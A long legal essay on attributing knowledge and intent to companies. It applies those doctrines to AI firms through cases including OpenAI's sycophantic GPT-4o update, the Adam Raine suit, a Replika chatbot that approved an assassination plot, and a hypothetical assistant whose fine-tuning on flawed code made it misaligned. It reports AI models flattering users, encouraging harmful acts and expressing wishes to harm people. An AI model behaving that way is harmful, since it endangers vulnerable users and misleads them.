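Justice James Edelman reached the same result by a slightly different route. He explained that imputation from a particular person is the usual method, but if senior people who control the company have authorised a system, a court can attribute what automated processes or employees do under it directly to the company. He compared this to Australian football, where a team can score when an opponent forces the ball over the line, even though none of its own players kicked it.

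Edelman defined intention as choosing something for its own sake or as a means to something else. A man who boards a plane to Manchester to escape his pursuers intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place he wants to be. The college's new system made more money by enrolling cheated students, though the college did not want them for their own sake. The regulator did not have to prove that any individual had chosen this.

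### How much the case decided

All seven judges dismissed the college's appeal, but fewer adopted the reasoning about systems. Justices Gordon and Edelman clearly did. Justice Beech-Jones agreed with the part of Gordon's judgment on the meaning of unconscionable conduct. That part includes her general remarks about a company's state of mind, but ends just before she applies them to the college's intention. Justice Steward accepted Gordon's statement of the principle behind unconscionable conduct, but insisted that such conduct must involve serious moral wrongdoing.

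Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts Steward and Beech-Jones as supporters of Gordon's reasoning, while Bant says only that this is arguable. Neither counts the other three judges as supporters. The theory therefore has firm support from two of the seven judges and perhaps support from four, and a later court could treat it as a minority view.

The case also did not involve a company in which nobody knew. The trial judge found that key people at the college knew about both the dishonest agents and the unsuitable students. Blake Wills, the chief operating officer of the college's parent company, also knew, and the judges held him personally liable. Ordinary imputation would have been enough to show the college's knowledge.

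An earlier case against another training company, known as Empower, comes closer. As Bant describes it, the regulator did not allege that any officer knew of a particular recruiter's misconduct, and no scripts or training materials told recruiters to mislead people. The judge still found an unconscionable system. Empower had targeted disadvantaged communities, paid for laptops and gift vouchers to attract students, and sent out recruiters who had almost no training and worked on commission. Even here the company knew its general method, because it was paying for it, but the finding did not require anyone to know which recruiter had misled which student.

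### Corporate culture, senior managers and failing to prevent crime

Australia had already allowed criminal courts to look beyond individuals. Under section 12.3 of its federal Criminal Code, if a crime requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, a court must attribute that mental state to a company that authorised or permitted the crime, even if only tacitly. Prosecutors can prove the authorisation or permission through the conduct of the board or a senior manager. They can also prove it by showing that the company had a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance", or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law. This culture includes the attitudes, policies, rules and practices of the whole company or of the part where the offence happened.

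Section 12.4 lets a court add together the conduct of several employees and find the company negligent, even if no individual employee was. Australian lawmakers required something more for the serious mental states.

English criminal law was much narrower. Under the directing-mind rule, a court attributes to a company only the state of mind of the few people who represent its "directing mind and will", such as the board and the managing director. In 1971 the House of Lords held that a Tesco store manager was not one of these people, so Tesco avoided conviction after he failed to notice that his shop had run out of washing powder at the advertised price. In 2018 a judge refused to let prosecutors pursue Barclays over a fundraising deal, because the board had not given even very senior executives full authority over the deal and so they were not the bank's directing mind for that purpose. Bant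 cites the common complaint that the rule works best against small companies, where prosecutors need it least.

Parliament widened the rule in 2023. If a senior manager commits an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, while acting within the scope of his authority, the company is guilty too. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the business, so the category extends well below the board. The government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill contained a clause extending this to every crime. The wider rule makes it easier to find the guilty person in a large company, but under it the company is still guilty only if an individual is.

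Britain has also created offences of failing to prevent a crime, beginning with bribery in 2010. If an employee or agent pays a bribe to benefit the company, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar offence has covered fraud since September 2025, but it applies only to large organisations, which have a defence if their procedures were reasonable. Prosecutors must show that somebody committed the underlying crime, but not that anyone in management knew about it.

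### The false certificate under each rule

The rules give different answers in the false certificate case, where employee A honestly certifies that there is no conflict of interest but employee B knows that there is one. The answers also depend on how the company prepared its certificates. In one version, the company asks every department about conflicts before A signs, but B is ill on the day it asks. In the other, A has signed such certificates for years without asking anyone, and his managers are content with this.

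| Rule | The company checks, but the check fails once | The company never checks |
|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | Does not know, because no single employee knew both facts | The same |
| Simple addition | Knows that the certificate is false | The same |
| Diamantis | Probably does not know | Knows, if asking was cheap and similar companies ask |
| Elliott | No addition, if the company shows that the lapse was unusual | A jury may add the facts together |
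| Bant | Made a mistake, if it can prove one | Probably reckless; may know, if false certificates kept appearing |
| Australia's culture rule | Probably lacks the mental state | Has it, if prosecutors prove a culture that led to false certificates |
| England's directing-mind and senior-manager rules | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless a senior manager committed the offence |
| Failure to prevent fraud | Not guilty | Not guilty, because nobody committed fraud |

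Adding together what each employee knows is the only approach that makes a company culpable when a check fails once. Few people would want that result, so the other theories of corporate knowledge are better on this point.

The bottom rows are more surprising. The failure-to-prevent offence doesn't apply here, although it seems well suited to a company that never checks, because fraud requires dishonesty and neither A nor B was dishonest. These offences apply when a company fails to stop a guilty employee, so they don't cover a wrong that innocent employees produce between them.

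Under most of these theories, even the company that never checks has not made a wilful false statement. On Bant's theory, the company intends to issue certificates without checking them and knows that it does so. But the system presumably produces mostly true certificates, so it would be hard to say that the company intends the false ones rather than being reckless about them. Australia's rule could go further, because once prosecutors have proved the culture, it attributes whatever mental state the crime requires, including intention. That makes it the most powerful of these rules, so a court would need to be careful about what counts as proof.

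### Mistakes, culture and carelessness

A system can produce results that its designers never wanted. The college is an easy case because its extra money came from harming students. Suppose instead that a delivery company's route software regularly sends vans past a school at closing time. Bant's second step might allow a court to find that the company intends the danger, since the system usually produces it. Under Edelman's definition, the company does not intend the danger, because it earns nothing from it and did not choose it as a means to anything. Edelman's answer seems better, and if the company has heard about the problem and done nothing, recklessness describes its fault well enough.

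Unreported harm is a further difficulty, since a company can hardly correct a fault it has not heard about. Bant replies that leaving something out is also a design choice, so a company that sets up no way to receive complaints cannot defend itself by saying it received none. This is fair to a business like the college, which worked in an industry already notorious for the same abuse, but less fair to a new business that didn't think of the problem.

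Elliott doubts that a company's culture can be proved in court. He fears that judges relying on broad evidence of culture would decide more or less arbitrarily whether the company was to blame, and he prefers to examine particular controls. Bant similarly treats culture as something general that a company puts into effect through its everyday systems. She answers the objection that her theory is too complicated for a courtroom by pointing to the Australian consumer cases, where regulators at first struggled to prove a system instead of individual wrongs, then learned to do it with pay structures, sales scripts and refund terms. This reply works for companies that do the same thing to thousands of customers, but a single event leaves much less of a pattern to examine.

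The most serious objection is that an objective test may treat carelessness as knowledge or intent, which was the original complaint against simple addition. This objection is weaker against Bant's first and third steps, because a company that signs certificates without checking does know that it isn't checking. It is stronger on recklessness, where she would let a court find that the company foresaw a risk because the risk was obvious. People often miss obvious risks, and the *Model Penal Code* calls that negligence.

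The college case contains traces of the same slide. Gordon wrote that the college "knew or ought to have known" that its extra revenue would come at the expense of unsuitable students, and the second half of that phrase is the language of negligence. The judges were stricter about Wills himself, who could be liable only if he actually knew the essential facts. Beech-Jones explained this standard through an older case about a lorry with defective brakes, in which the same court had held that showing the employer ought to have known of the defect was not enough.

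The slip made no difference to the college, which had the audit, its own withdrawal figures and more than 200 recorded complaints about agents, but it would matter a great deal to a company with no such warnings. Courts could protect such a company by requiring proof that a warning had reached it, as the inspector's warning reached Sawyer Transport's president, before treating an obvious risk as one the company knew about.

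## What would these rules find inside a single AI company?

Suppose one company does everything in the school assistant case. Its research department knows what training on flawed code can do to its model, its education department knows that its training data contain such code, and its support staff know that students ask about their health. No department knows what the others know, and the student is injured as before.

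When all three departments belong to one company, a court doesn't have to decide whether one company can be held responsible for what another knew. The departments also have the same managers, who could have told them to share what they knew.

### Two claims against the company

A court's findings would depend on what the law requires. In one hypothetical case, a statute punishes companies that supply schools with a product they know to be dangerous to children. In another, schools sue for fraud because the company's brochure called its assistant safe, and they have to prove an intent to deceive.

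| Rule | Did the company know that the assistant was dangerous? | Did it intend to deceive the schools? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | Only that it might be, unless the researchers had tested the same model on similar data | No |
| Science Applications | No, but it may have been reckless | No, unless some employee did |
| Diamantis's test of effort and obviousness | Only that it might be, and only if connecting the facts was easy | The test does not cover intent |
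| Systems intentionality | Probably not, but it may have been reckless | Possibly, if it routinely described tests that it did not run |

Simple addition is the most favourable of these rules for a prosecutor, but even it fails on the first claim on the current facts. Someone who knew all three facts would have good reason to suspect a fault. But nobody tested the assistant, and the *Model Penal Code* requires awareness of a high probability, which is more than suspicion.

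The first claim could succeed if the researchers, like the developer in an earlier example, had seen this model become misaligned every time they trained it on flawed code. A single company is more likely to have such results than three separate companies, because its researchers work on the model that its other departments sell. A court that added these results to what the education department knew could find that the company was aware of a high probability that the assistant was faulty. The support staff's knowledge would show the danger to children. The fraud claim would still fail, because whoever wrote the brochure believed it.

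Under the Science Applications ruling, a jury could not combine the departments' facts, but it could consider why nobody had brought them together. The company would look careless if, say, the researchers had posted their finding on an internal web page and the checklist for new products covered only privacy and copyright. If the head of research had warned executives that product teams never saw safety findings, and the executives had left the checklist unchanged, a jury could reasonably find reckless disregard. Reckless disregard would satisfy the False Claims Act but not the imaginary statute, which requires knowledge.

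Under Diamantis's test, an AI company would struggle to argue that connecting its own documents would have taken too much effort. If it has software that searches its files and answers questions about them, an engineer could have asked whether the training data posed any known safety problem and received the researchers' finding within a minute. Whether the conclusion was obvious depends on whether other AI companies make the same connection. The test covers only conclusions from information the company already has, so it excludes the result of an experiment that nobody ran.

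On Bant's theory of systems intentionality, if the company tests each fine-tuned model only on the subject of its training, it intends to release products without wider tests and knows that it does so. Knowing its own procedure is different from knowing that the assistant is dangerous.

The fraud claim could succeed on this theory if the brochure described the company's release procedure. Suppose sales staff routinely tell schools that the company tests every assistant on health questions, but the procedure includes no such test. The company knows the main features of its own procedure, so it knows the statement is false. If the sales script usually misleads schools, a court could find that the company intended this, even if each salesperson believed the script. A single brochure calling the assistant "safe" would not support that finding, which requires a repeated practice.

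### An update that felt slightly off

A real problem of this kind began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with an update that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company completed the release on 25 April, adjusted the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

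OpenAI routinely tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them. This update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

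Before the release, different people at OpenAI had different parts of the picture:

- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style.
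- Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Their work was not yet part of the checks before a release, and none of those checks measured sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because of the good response from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The people who took that decision had both the test results and the testers' doubts, and ordinary imputation treats what they knew as the company's knowledge, so no pooling is needed. But they had only a vague unease to weigh against good measurements, which is well short of knowing that the model was sycophantic. If a court added the researchers' understanding of the sycophancy risk, the unease would become a more specific suspicion. Diamantis's test would probably go about as far, since asking the testers whether the model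 was flattering them would have taken little effort.

Bant's theory would favour OpenAI on the question of mistake, because the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI wrote its account of the failure afterwards and had reasons to present it as an honest mistake. But the account would make it harder to plead the same mistake again. In it, OpenAI wrote that good scores had hidden a fault its testers had partly noticed, and promised to block releases over such concerns even when the measurements looked good. If it overrode its testers again, a court could treat the published account as a warning, much like the inspector's warning to Sawyer Transport.

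### What OpenAI allegedly knew about Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later talked to it about suicide. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court in August 2025.

Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's executives knew that features encouraging emotional attachment would endanger minors. It also alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o before its release in May 2024. If the Raines prove this, respondeat superior is enough, because named or identifiable people had the knowledge.

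Other allegations concern a general weakness in GPT-4o. The complaint cites OpenAI's later report on GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests but 73.5% in longer conversations, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges. The Raines treat this as an admission. They allege that OpenAI learned of the problem either during testing or in the months after the release, but its statement does not show when.

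The remaining allegations concern Adam himself and rest on records made by software. OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for harmful content, allegedly analysed everything he sent as he sent it. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16 and that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". The Raines allege that OpenAI could have ended the conversations or passed them to a human reviewer, and that its systems never stopped any of them.

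According to Fortune (2025), the family alleged that ChatGPT sometimes offered Adam crisis resources but often did not, and OpenAI said that GPT-5 had made significant progress in reducing sycophancy and avoiding emotional reliance. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) reports that suits with similar allegations were still pending in May 2026.

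The Raines are suing mainly for negligence and a defective product, so they may win without proving that OpenAI knew about Adam's crisis. Knowledge would matter more to any award of punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. California's Civil Code allows these against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent committed or approved malice, fraud or oppression. Software flags that no manager saw would not meet that requirement on their own.

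### Claims by public authorities

Public authorities can also bring cases, either to enforce consumer protection law or to prosecute a crime. For example, a state could sue a chatbot company for telling the public that its product was safe for children when it was not.

The relevant knowledge would be what the company itself knew when it described its product to the public. As with the false certificate, the people who tell the public that a product is safe are often not the people who have seen the test results. A state can often win a consumer protection case by showing that a statement was misleading, regardless of who knew what, though proof of knowledge may increase the penalty.

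In a criminal prosecution, by contrast, the company's state of mind could decide the outcome. To treat a chatbot's encouragement as help with a crime, prosecutors would have to show that someone other than the chatbot had a guilty mind.

Krook describes the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he was an assassin and planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied with approval. Police arrested Chail with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement contributed to the crime, but did not consider whether the company behind it was liable. Krook thinks that a person who gave the same answers would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Unless an employee had read the conversation, nobody at the company knew about the plan, although its software had processed the messages.

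### Does a company know what only its software has registered?

Under respondeat superior, a court looks for an employee who knew. In a 2019 summary of his work for Oxford Law Blogs, Diamantis gives the example of a trading program that buys and sells shares on confidential information. A company whose traders did this would be in serious trouble, but a program is not an employee and has no state of mind to impute to the company. There is usually no guilty programmer either, and a program that learns for itself can do harm even if everyone who built it was careful. Diamantis fears that companies will automate too early because the law protects them when they do.

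The law already treats some of what software does as the company's own conduct. Petrin cites a 2024 decision in which a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot had given a customer. The decision does not settle whether a company also knows what customers tell its chatbot, although it may seem odd if it does not. The airline's customer did not have to prove that anyone there knew the information was wrong. The Sawyer case comes closer to the question of knowledge, since Judge Neville relied on facts in the company's own records, although employees had handled both sets of papers in that case.

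In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis argues that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what it has on its servers. The title refers to the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers's theory that a notebook or similar aid can form part of a person's mind. Diamantis proposes that if a company uses an algorithm in an employee's role, the law should treat the company as having the state of mind it would have had if employees had behaved in the same way. This rule avoids the question of whether software can think.

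The company in the Raine case can be compared with one that paid people to read messages and mark those about self-harm. If its staff had marked 377 messages from one boy and nobody had acted, a court would have little trouble finding that the company knew about those messages. It is hard to see why a company that used software instead should be treated more leniently.

The comparison is less helpful when the software does the job worse than a person would. According to the complaint, the moderation software scored a photograph in Adam's last conversation at 0% for self-harm risk, while ChatGPT's reply to him acknowledged what the photograph meant. If both allegations are true, two of OpenAI's programs assessed the same picture differently. A court would have to decide which program's output counted, or combine the knowledge of programs as earlier courts combined the knowledge of employees.

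False alarms are another difficulty. If a service received a billion messages a day and its software wrongly flagged one in every thousand, it would produce a million false flags a day, so a single flag is weak evidence. Twenty-three flags from one account, each scored above 90%, are much stronger evidence if the scores are accurate. But a novelist or a worried friend may also write about self-harm, so the flags are more reliable evidence of what the messages were about than of whether the sender was in danger.

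A workable rule might distinguish between storing information and sorting it. A company with billions of unexamined messages on its servers cannot know what is in them all. When it builds software to look for a particular danger, however, it has chosen what it wants to notice, and there is a good case for treating the results as its knowledge. But a company could then avoid knowledge by not looking, as it could by not auditing, unless the law required monitoring.

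### Algorithms as employees

Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, points out that corporate liability requires an injurious act as well as a state of mind, and that the law regards only people as acting. Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, proposes treating some algorithms as employees. A company would employ an algorithm if it substantially controlled and substantially benefited from it. If the algorithm then caused harm, the company would be liable just as if a human employee had caused it.

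The school assistant would qualify, since the company built it, can change or withdraw it, and earns money from it. If a human tutor carelessly gave a student a dangerous dose, the tutor's employer would be liable for negligence, so the injured student could sue the company on the same basis.

Claims that require knowledge or intent are harder. Petrin objects that even if the law recognised AI systems as agents, someone would still have to show that the system met every element of the wrong and acted within the scope of its tasks. The emergent misalignment experiments make this objection more pressing, because some of the models expressed a wish to harm people. If a court treated those words as an employee's state of mind, the company could be guilty of an intentional crime that none of its staff expected. That would be stricter than any other rule for pooling knowledge. A court might avoid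 this result by applying the existing requirement that an employee intend, at least in part, to benefit the company, since a model that wishes to harm its users is unlikely to be trying to help the company.

### A score for what a company could find out

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure corporate knowledge. For any fact, he considers every procedure that the company could use to establish it, such as a search of its documents or a statistical test. Each procedure gets a score between 0 and 1:

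score = (1 − e) ÷ (1 + t/T)

Here *e* is the chance that the procedure gives a wrong answer, *t* is the time or other resources it is expected to take, and *T* is a reference time. The company's score for the fact is the highest score among its procedures. The company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold. Both *T* and the threshold depend on the context.

The error rate *e* combines the chances that the procedure misses the right information (*a*), misreports it (*b*) and fails to catch the mistake when checking (*c*). If these failures are independent, *e* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*). A company would estimate these chances by testing the procedure on cases with known answers, and Perrier would use the pessimistic end of each estimate.

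He then matches the scores to the law's categories:

- **Actual knowledge:** the company ran a procedure with a high score.
- **Constructive knowledge**, where the law treats someone as knowing what he should have found out: a procedure with a good score was available, but nobody ran it.
- **Wilful blindness:** the company suspected the truth and deliberately avoided a cheap and nearly certain test. Perrier imagines a manager who fears for a new drug's approval and forbids a data scientist to check a suspected side effect.
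- **Recklessness:** the company relied on a procedure despite clear evidence that it was unreliable, or used an AI system for important decisions without checking it at all.

Suppose that questioning the school assistant on other subjects would take two hours and give the wrong verdict one time in ten. With a reference time of 24 hours, the score is 0.9 ÷ (1 + 2/24), or about 0.83, which a court might well call constructive knowledge. The score has an advantage here over simple addition, which cannot account for a test that nobody ran. But constructive knowledge means that the company ought to have known, so it would not satisfy the imaginary statute about dangerous products.

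The result also depends heavily on numbers that Perrier does not settle. With a reference time of one hour, the same test scores only 0.3. He suggests deriving thresholds from regulators' guidance and enforcement. That would take a lot of work, and a court would still have to choose between plausible figures.

A deeper problem is that the formula depends on a procedure's cost and accuracy, so it measures how well the company could find something out, whatever the answer turns out to be. Perrier overlooks this in an example about a company that monitors its medical devices. The reliable monitor finds that too many devices are failing, and he concludes that the score for their safety is low. But by his own formula, a quick and reliable monitor has a high score whether or not the devices are safe. A court would therefore need both the score and the test result.

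Better technology can only raise a company's score, so a firm counts as knowing more as soon as it starts using good search software. To stop firms from staying ignorant by keeping old systems, Perrier argues that a bank has constructive knowledge of fraud it missed if it could have built a modern fraud detector, as its competitors had. But the formula counts the procedures available to a company, and a detector the bank never built is available only in a loose sense. If courts include everything a company could have built, they are again asking what a reasonable company would do.

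Perrier tried the measure on two invented firms with 62 documents between them. Some of the documents used phrases such as "market harmony" to mean price-fixing. One firm searched by keyword and the other with an AI system. He designed the exercise to produce clearly different results, so it illustrates the measure but does not test whether it would work in a real company.

### Collective scienter and reckless systems

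Petrin thinks existing law can deal with most harm done by AI. He writes that American courts have sometimes held companies liable on the basis of "collective scienter", by combining the actions or states of mind of several agents. One of his examples is *Romo v. Ford Motor Co.* (2002), an appeals decision from California, where the Raines are suing. For AI, he would have courts ask whether the company as a whole had failed to meet objective standards of care.

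That question suits the one-company school assistant case, because a jury could find the company careless without finding a careless employee. But the question is about negligence, and Petrin takes the idea from a doctrine about guilty states of mind. He also reads the cases generously, since most judges who have considered collective scienter in securities fraud have looked for a guilty person in the company.

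Petrin accepts that a gap remains where an offence requires knowledge or intent that nobody behind the AI system had. He considers it narrow, partly because victims can usually sue for negligence instead. This is a good answer for the injured student but less reassuring for a prosecutor, because the gap covers both imaginary claims against the company.

Krook would apply systems intentionality directly to AI developers. He argues that harm often results from the whole process of making a product, for example from poor data or too little testing, without any individual intending or foreseeing it. In his view, a company with a poor safety culture, no safety standards and no procedure for testing its products has a reckless state of mind. If such a company decides to release an AI agent, he infers that it did not intend the agent to have safeguards. He accepts that civil and criminal law would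 have to change before courts could use this approach.

Krook's proposal works best against a company that does almost nothing about safety. OpenAI had automated tests, user trials and expert reviewers in April 2025 and still released a faulty update. In a case like that, a court would have to decide how good a company's tests need to be, which is again the ordinary question in a negligence case. Krook also treats the Captain Cook College judgment as if the whole court had adopted Bant's theory, but only two of the seven judges clearly did.

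A company that did not run a test was not necessarily aware of the risk. A new business that has never heard of emergent misalignment is careless at most if it fails to check for it. In the one-company school assistant case, the researchers had heard of it, but their finding never left the research department. If it had reached the people who approve new products, the company's conduct would look reckless. Krook would therefore have to count the lack of any way to pass the finding on as part of the company's poor system, and prosecutors would need evidence that somebody had noticed this problem before the student was hurt.

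## Can knowledge be pooled across separate companies?

All the decisions described so far combined facts held inside one company. In the original school assistant case, the facts are spread across three companies, which had no shared managers who could have arranged a comparison. Whether a court could still combine the facts depends on why it is fair to combine facts held within one company.

### The argument for pooling

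The reasons that judges and scholars give for pooling fit together as an argument with four premises:

1. The organisation decides which of its people learn what.
2. The facts that its people hold would together reveal the risk.
3. The organisation could bring those facts together at a reasonable cost.
4. The organisation has a duty to act on a risk of that kind.

If all four are true, the organisation is responsible for its ignorance, and it seems fair to treat it as knowing what the facts reveal. Sawyer Transport is a good example. The company had different employees handle the logs and the citations, and a citation plainly contradicted the log for the same day. A clerk could have compared the two, and federal law made the company answerable for false logs.

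Nobody runs a supply chain this way. One company in the chain might still satisfy the premises by itself, depending largely on who does the fine-tuning.

### When the developer hosts the fine-tuning

A developer that hosts the fine-tuning has a good deal of control over who learns what. It writes the terms that determine whether its staff or software may examine customers' data, and it decides how much of its research to share with customers. It has no say in what the deployer tells the fine-tuner. The fine-tuner deals with both the developer and the deployer but cannot make either share what it knows.

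The developer has access to two of the three facts, because its researchers know about the hazard and the flawed code is on its servers. A person who knew both would have good reason to test the assistant. The developer lacks the deployer's fact, although it isn't hard to guess that teenagers will ask a study assistant about more than their homework.

If testing a model takes 50 answers, a developer that hosts 1,000 fine-tuning jobs a week would need 50,000 answers a week, a small number for a service that answers millions of questions a day. The developer would also need a way to judge the answers and deal with false alarms.

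The argument for pooling knowledge across companies is weakest on duty. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the general American rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care. Each of the three companies therefore owes students some care in its own work, but it doesn't follow that any of them has to find out what the others know. Trucking companies had to collect their drivers' logs, but ordinary injury law has no similar rule requiring a company to find out what its customers' customers ask.

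American product law also limits the liability of companies that supply components. The maker of a sound component is normally liable for a dangerous finished product only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component. A developer that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers arguably does this.

### When the fine-tuner downloads the weights

A developer that has published its model's weights could have tested its own copy before release, but not an assistant it had never seen.

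The fine-tuner is in a better position, because it could have assembled something close to all three facts. It has the training data and the finished model, and it could have read the published research and asked the deployer what students talk about.

But this makes pooling almost unnecessary, because a fine-tuner that fails to look into its own product can be sued for ordinary negligence.

| Premise | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloaded weights |
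|---|---|---|
| One company decides who learns what | Partly. The developer controls access to the data and to its research, but not what the deployer says | No. The developer loses contact with its users |
| The facts together reveal the risk | Partly. They show a serious risk, not a certainty | Partly, for the same reason |
| One company could combine the facts at reasonable cost | Mostly. The developer could question every model it fine-tunes | Only the fine-tuner could |
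| That company has a duty to act | It owes care in its own work, but has no general duty to collect other companies' facts | The same for the fine-tuner |

No company satisfies all four premises in either arrangement. The hosting developer comes closest, and a fair rule would count against it only what it could have worked out from facts within its reach. Treating all three companies as knowing everything would be much harder to defend, because the deployer would be treated as knowing about security flaws in code it had no access to.

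The number of companies matters less than who controls them. If a company that ran the whole business turned its three departments into legally separate subsidiaries but still decided what each could tell the others, it would satisfy the premises about control and cost as fully as before. Courts already have several ways to hold one company responsible for what another did or knew, and these differ in the link between the companies that a claimant must prove.

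### Agency and the Workday case

An agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, called the principal, and under the principal's control. American law generally treats the principal as knowing what its agent knows, if the knowledge matters to the agent's job. This rule is the closest thing in existing law to pooling knowledge across companies.

Knowledge is imputed only from agent to principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* also excludes facts that the agent has a duty to someone else to keep secret.

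In the school assistant case, the fine-tuner buys a service from the developer and sells a product to the deployer, and a seller is not normally the buyer's agent. If the deployer had hired the fine-tuner to build the assistant under its close direction, a court might find that the fine-tuner was its agent and treat the deployer as knowing about the flawed code. If the developer were also the fine-tuner's agent, the deployer might be treated as knowing all three facts. That would be strange, because the deployer is the company least able to understand them.

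A lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software, is testing how far the law of agency extends to AI suppliers. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down, according to a 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination. The federal statutes on race and age discrimination at work define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.

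Judge Rita Lin let the claim go ahead in 2024, finding it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, explains that the ruling relied heavily on how much decision-making the software had taken over.

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. She reasoned that the same evidence could show whether the system disadvantages older applicants, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood,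 *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

Workday's reply shows how a supply chain complicates a claim of this kind. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to break up the group of applicants, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It also says that applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear arguments on 9 March 2027.

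Mobley's age claim is about the effect of the software, so he does not have to prove that anyone at Workday knew of a bias or intended one, and the case does not involve pooled knowledge. A finding that Workday was the employers' agent could still affect what companies are treated as knowing in later cases, mostly to the employers' disadvantage. An employer might be treated as knowing what Workday's staff knew about faults in the tools, but Workday would not be treated as knowing how each employer had used them.

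### Joint enterprise and conspiracy

Members of a joint enterprise are liable for one another's negligence. Under the usual American test, a claimant must prove that the members had an agreement, a common purpose, a shared financial interest in that purpose and an equal right to direct the work.

The school assistant's three companies have contracts with one another, and all earn money from the assistant. But the deployer cannot tell the fine-tuner which data to use, and neither can tell the developer how to run its service. An equal right of control is rare in a chain of suppliers and customers. Even if a claimant could prove one, the rule would make each member liable for another's carelessness, but it would not combine what each company innocently knew into guilty knowledge.

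If, however, a developer and an education company formed a real partnership to build the assistant, partnership law would generally treat the partnership as knowing what each partner knew about the partnership's business. One legal entity would then be treated as knowing both the research and the facts about the training data, and the reasons for pooling knowledge inside a company would apply to it.

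Conspiracy requires an agreement to do something unlawful, or something lawful by unlawful means, and an intention to carry it out. Judge DuBois's ruling on the Pennsylvania bank shows that courts do not infer this intention by combining scattered facts. Nobody in the school assistant case agreed to anything unlawful.

Mukherjee and Chang discuss a harder example, in which competing companies let one AI system set their prices. They would treat each company's decision to hand its pricing to a system designed to keep prices high as the agreement. This is plausible if each company knows that its competitors are doing the same, but a fine-tuner does not join such a plan by buying access to a foundation model.

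### Aiding and abetting

A company that helps another commit a wrong can sometimes be liable for it. The leading modern case is *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Google and Twitter, alleging that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money and did too little to stop it.

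The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in another's wrong. The defendant must know it is playing a part in the wrong and must give substantial help, though strong evidence of one can partly make up for weak evidence of the other. The platforms had offered the group the same services they offered everyone else.

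In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew some dealers were selling to traffickers and kept supplying them through distributors. The court again ruled unanimously for the companies. Failing to police the dealers did not make the makers liable, because they had not joined in the illegal sales.

Two rulings in 2026 narrowed the kinds of help that can make a company liable for someone else's wrongdoing. In March, the US Supreme Court overturned a judgment of more than a billion dollars against Cox, an internet provider whose customers had copied music illegally. Justice Thomas wrote that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for illegal copying, and that a claimant can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged the copying or tailored the service to it. "Mere knowledge" of the copying is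 not enough. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann expects lawyers to cite the decision in future disputes about "errant AI actors".

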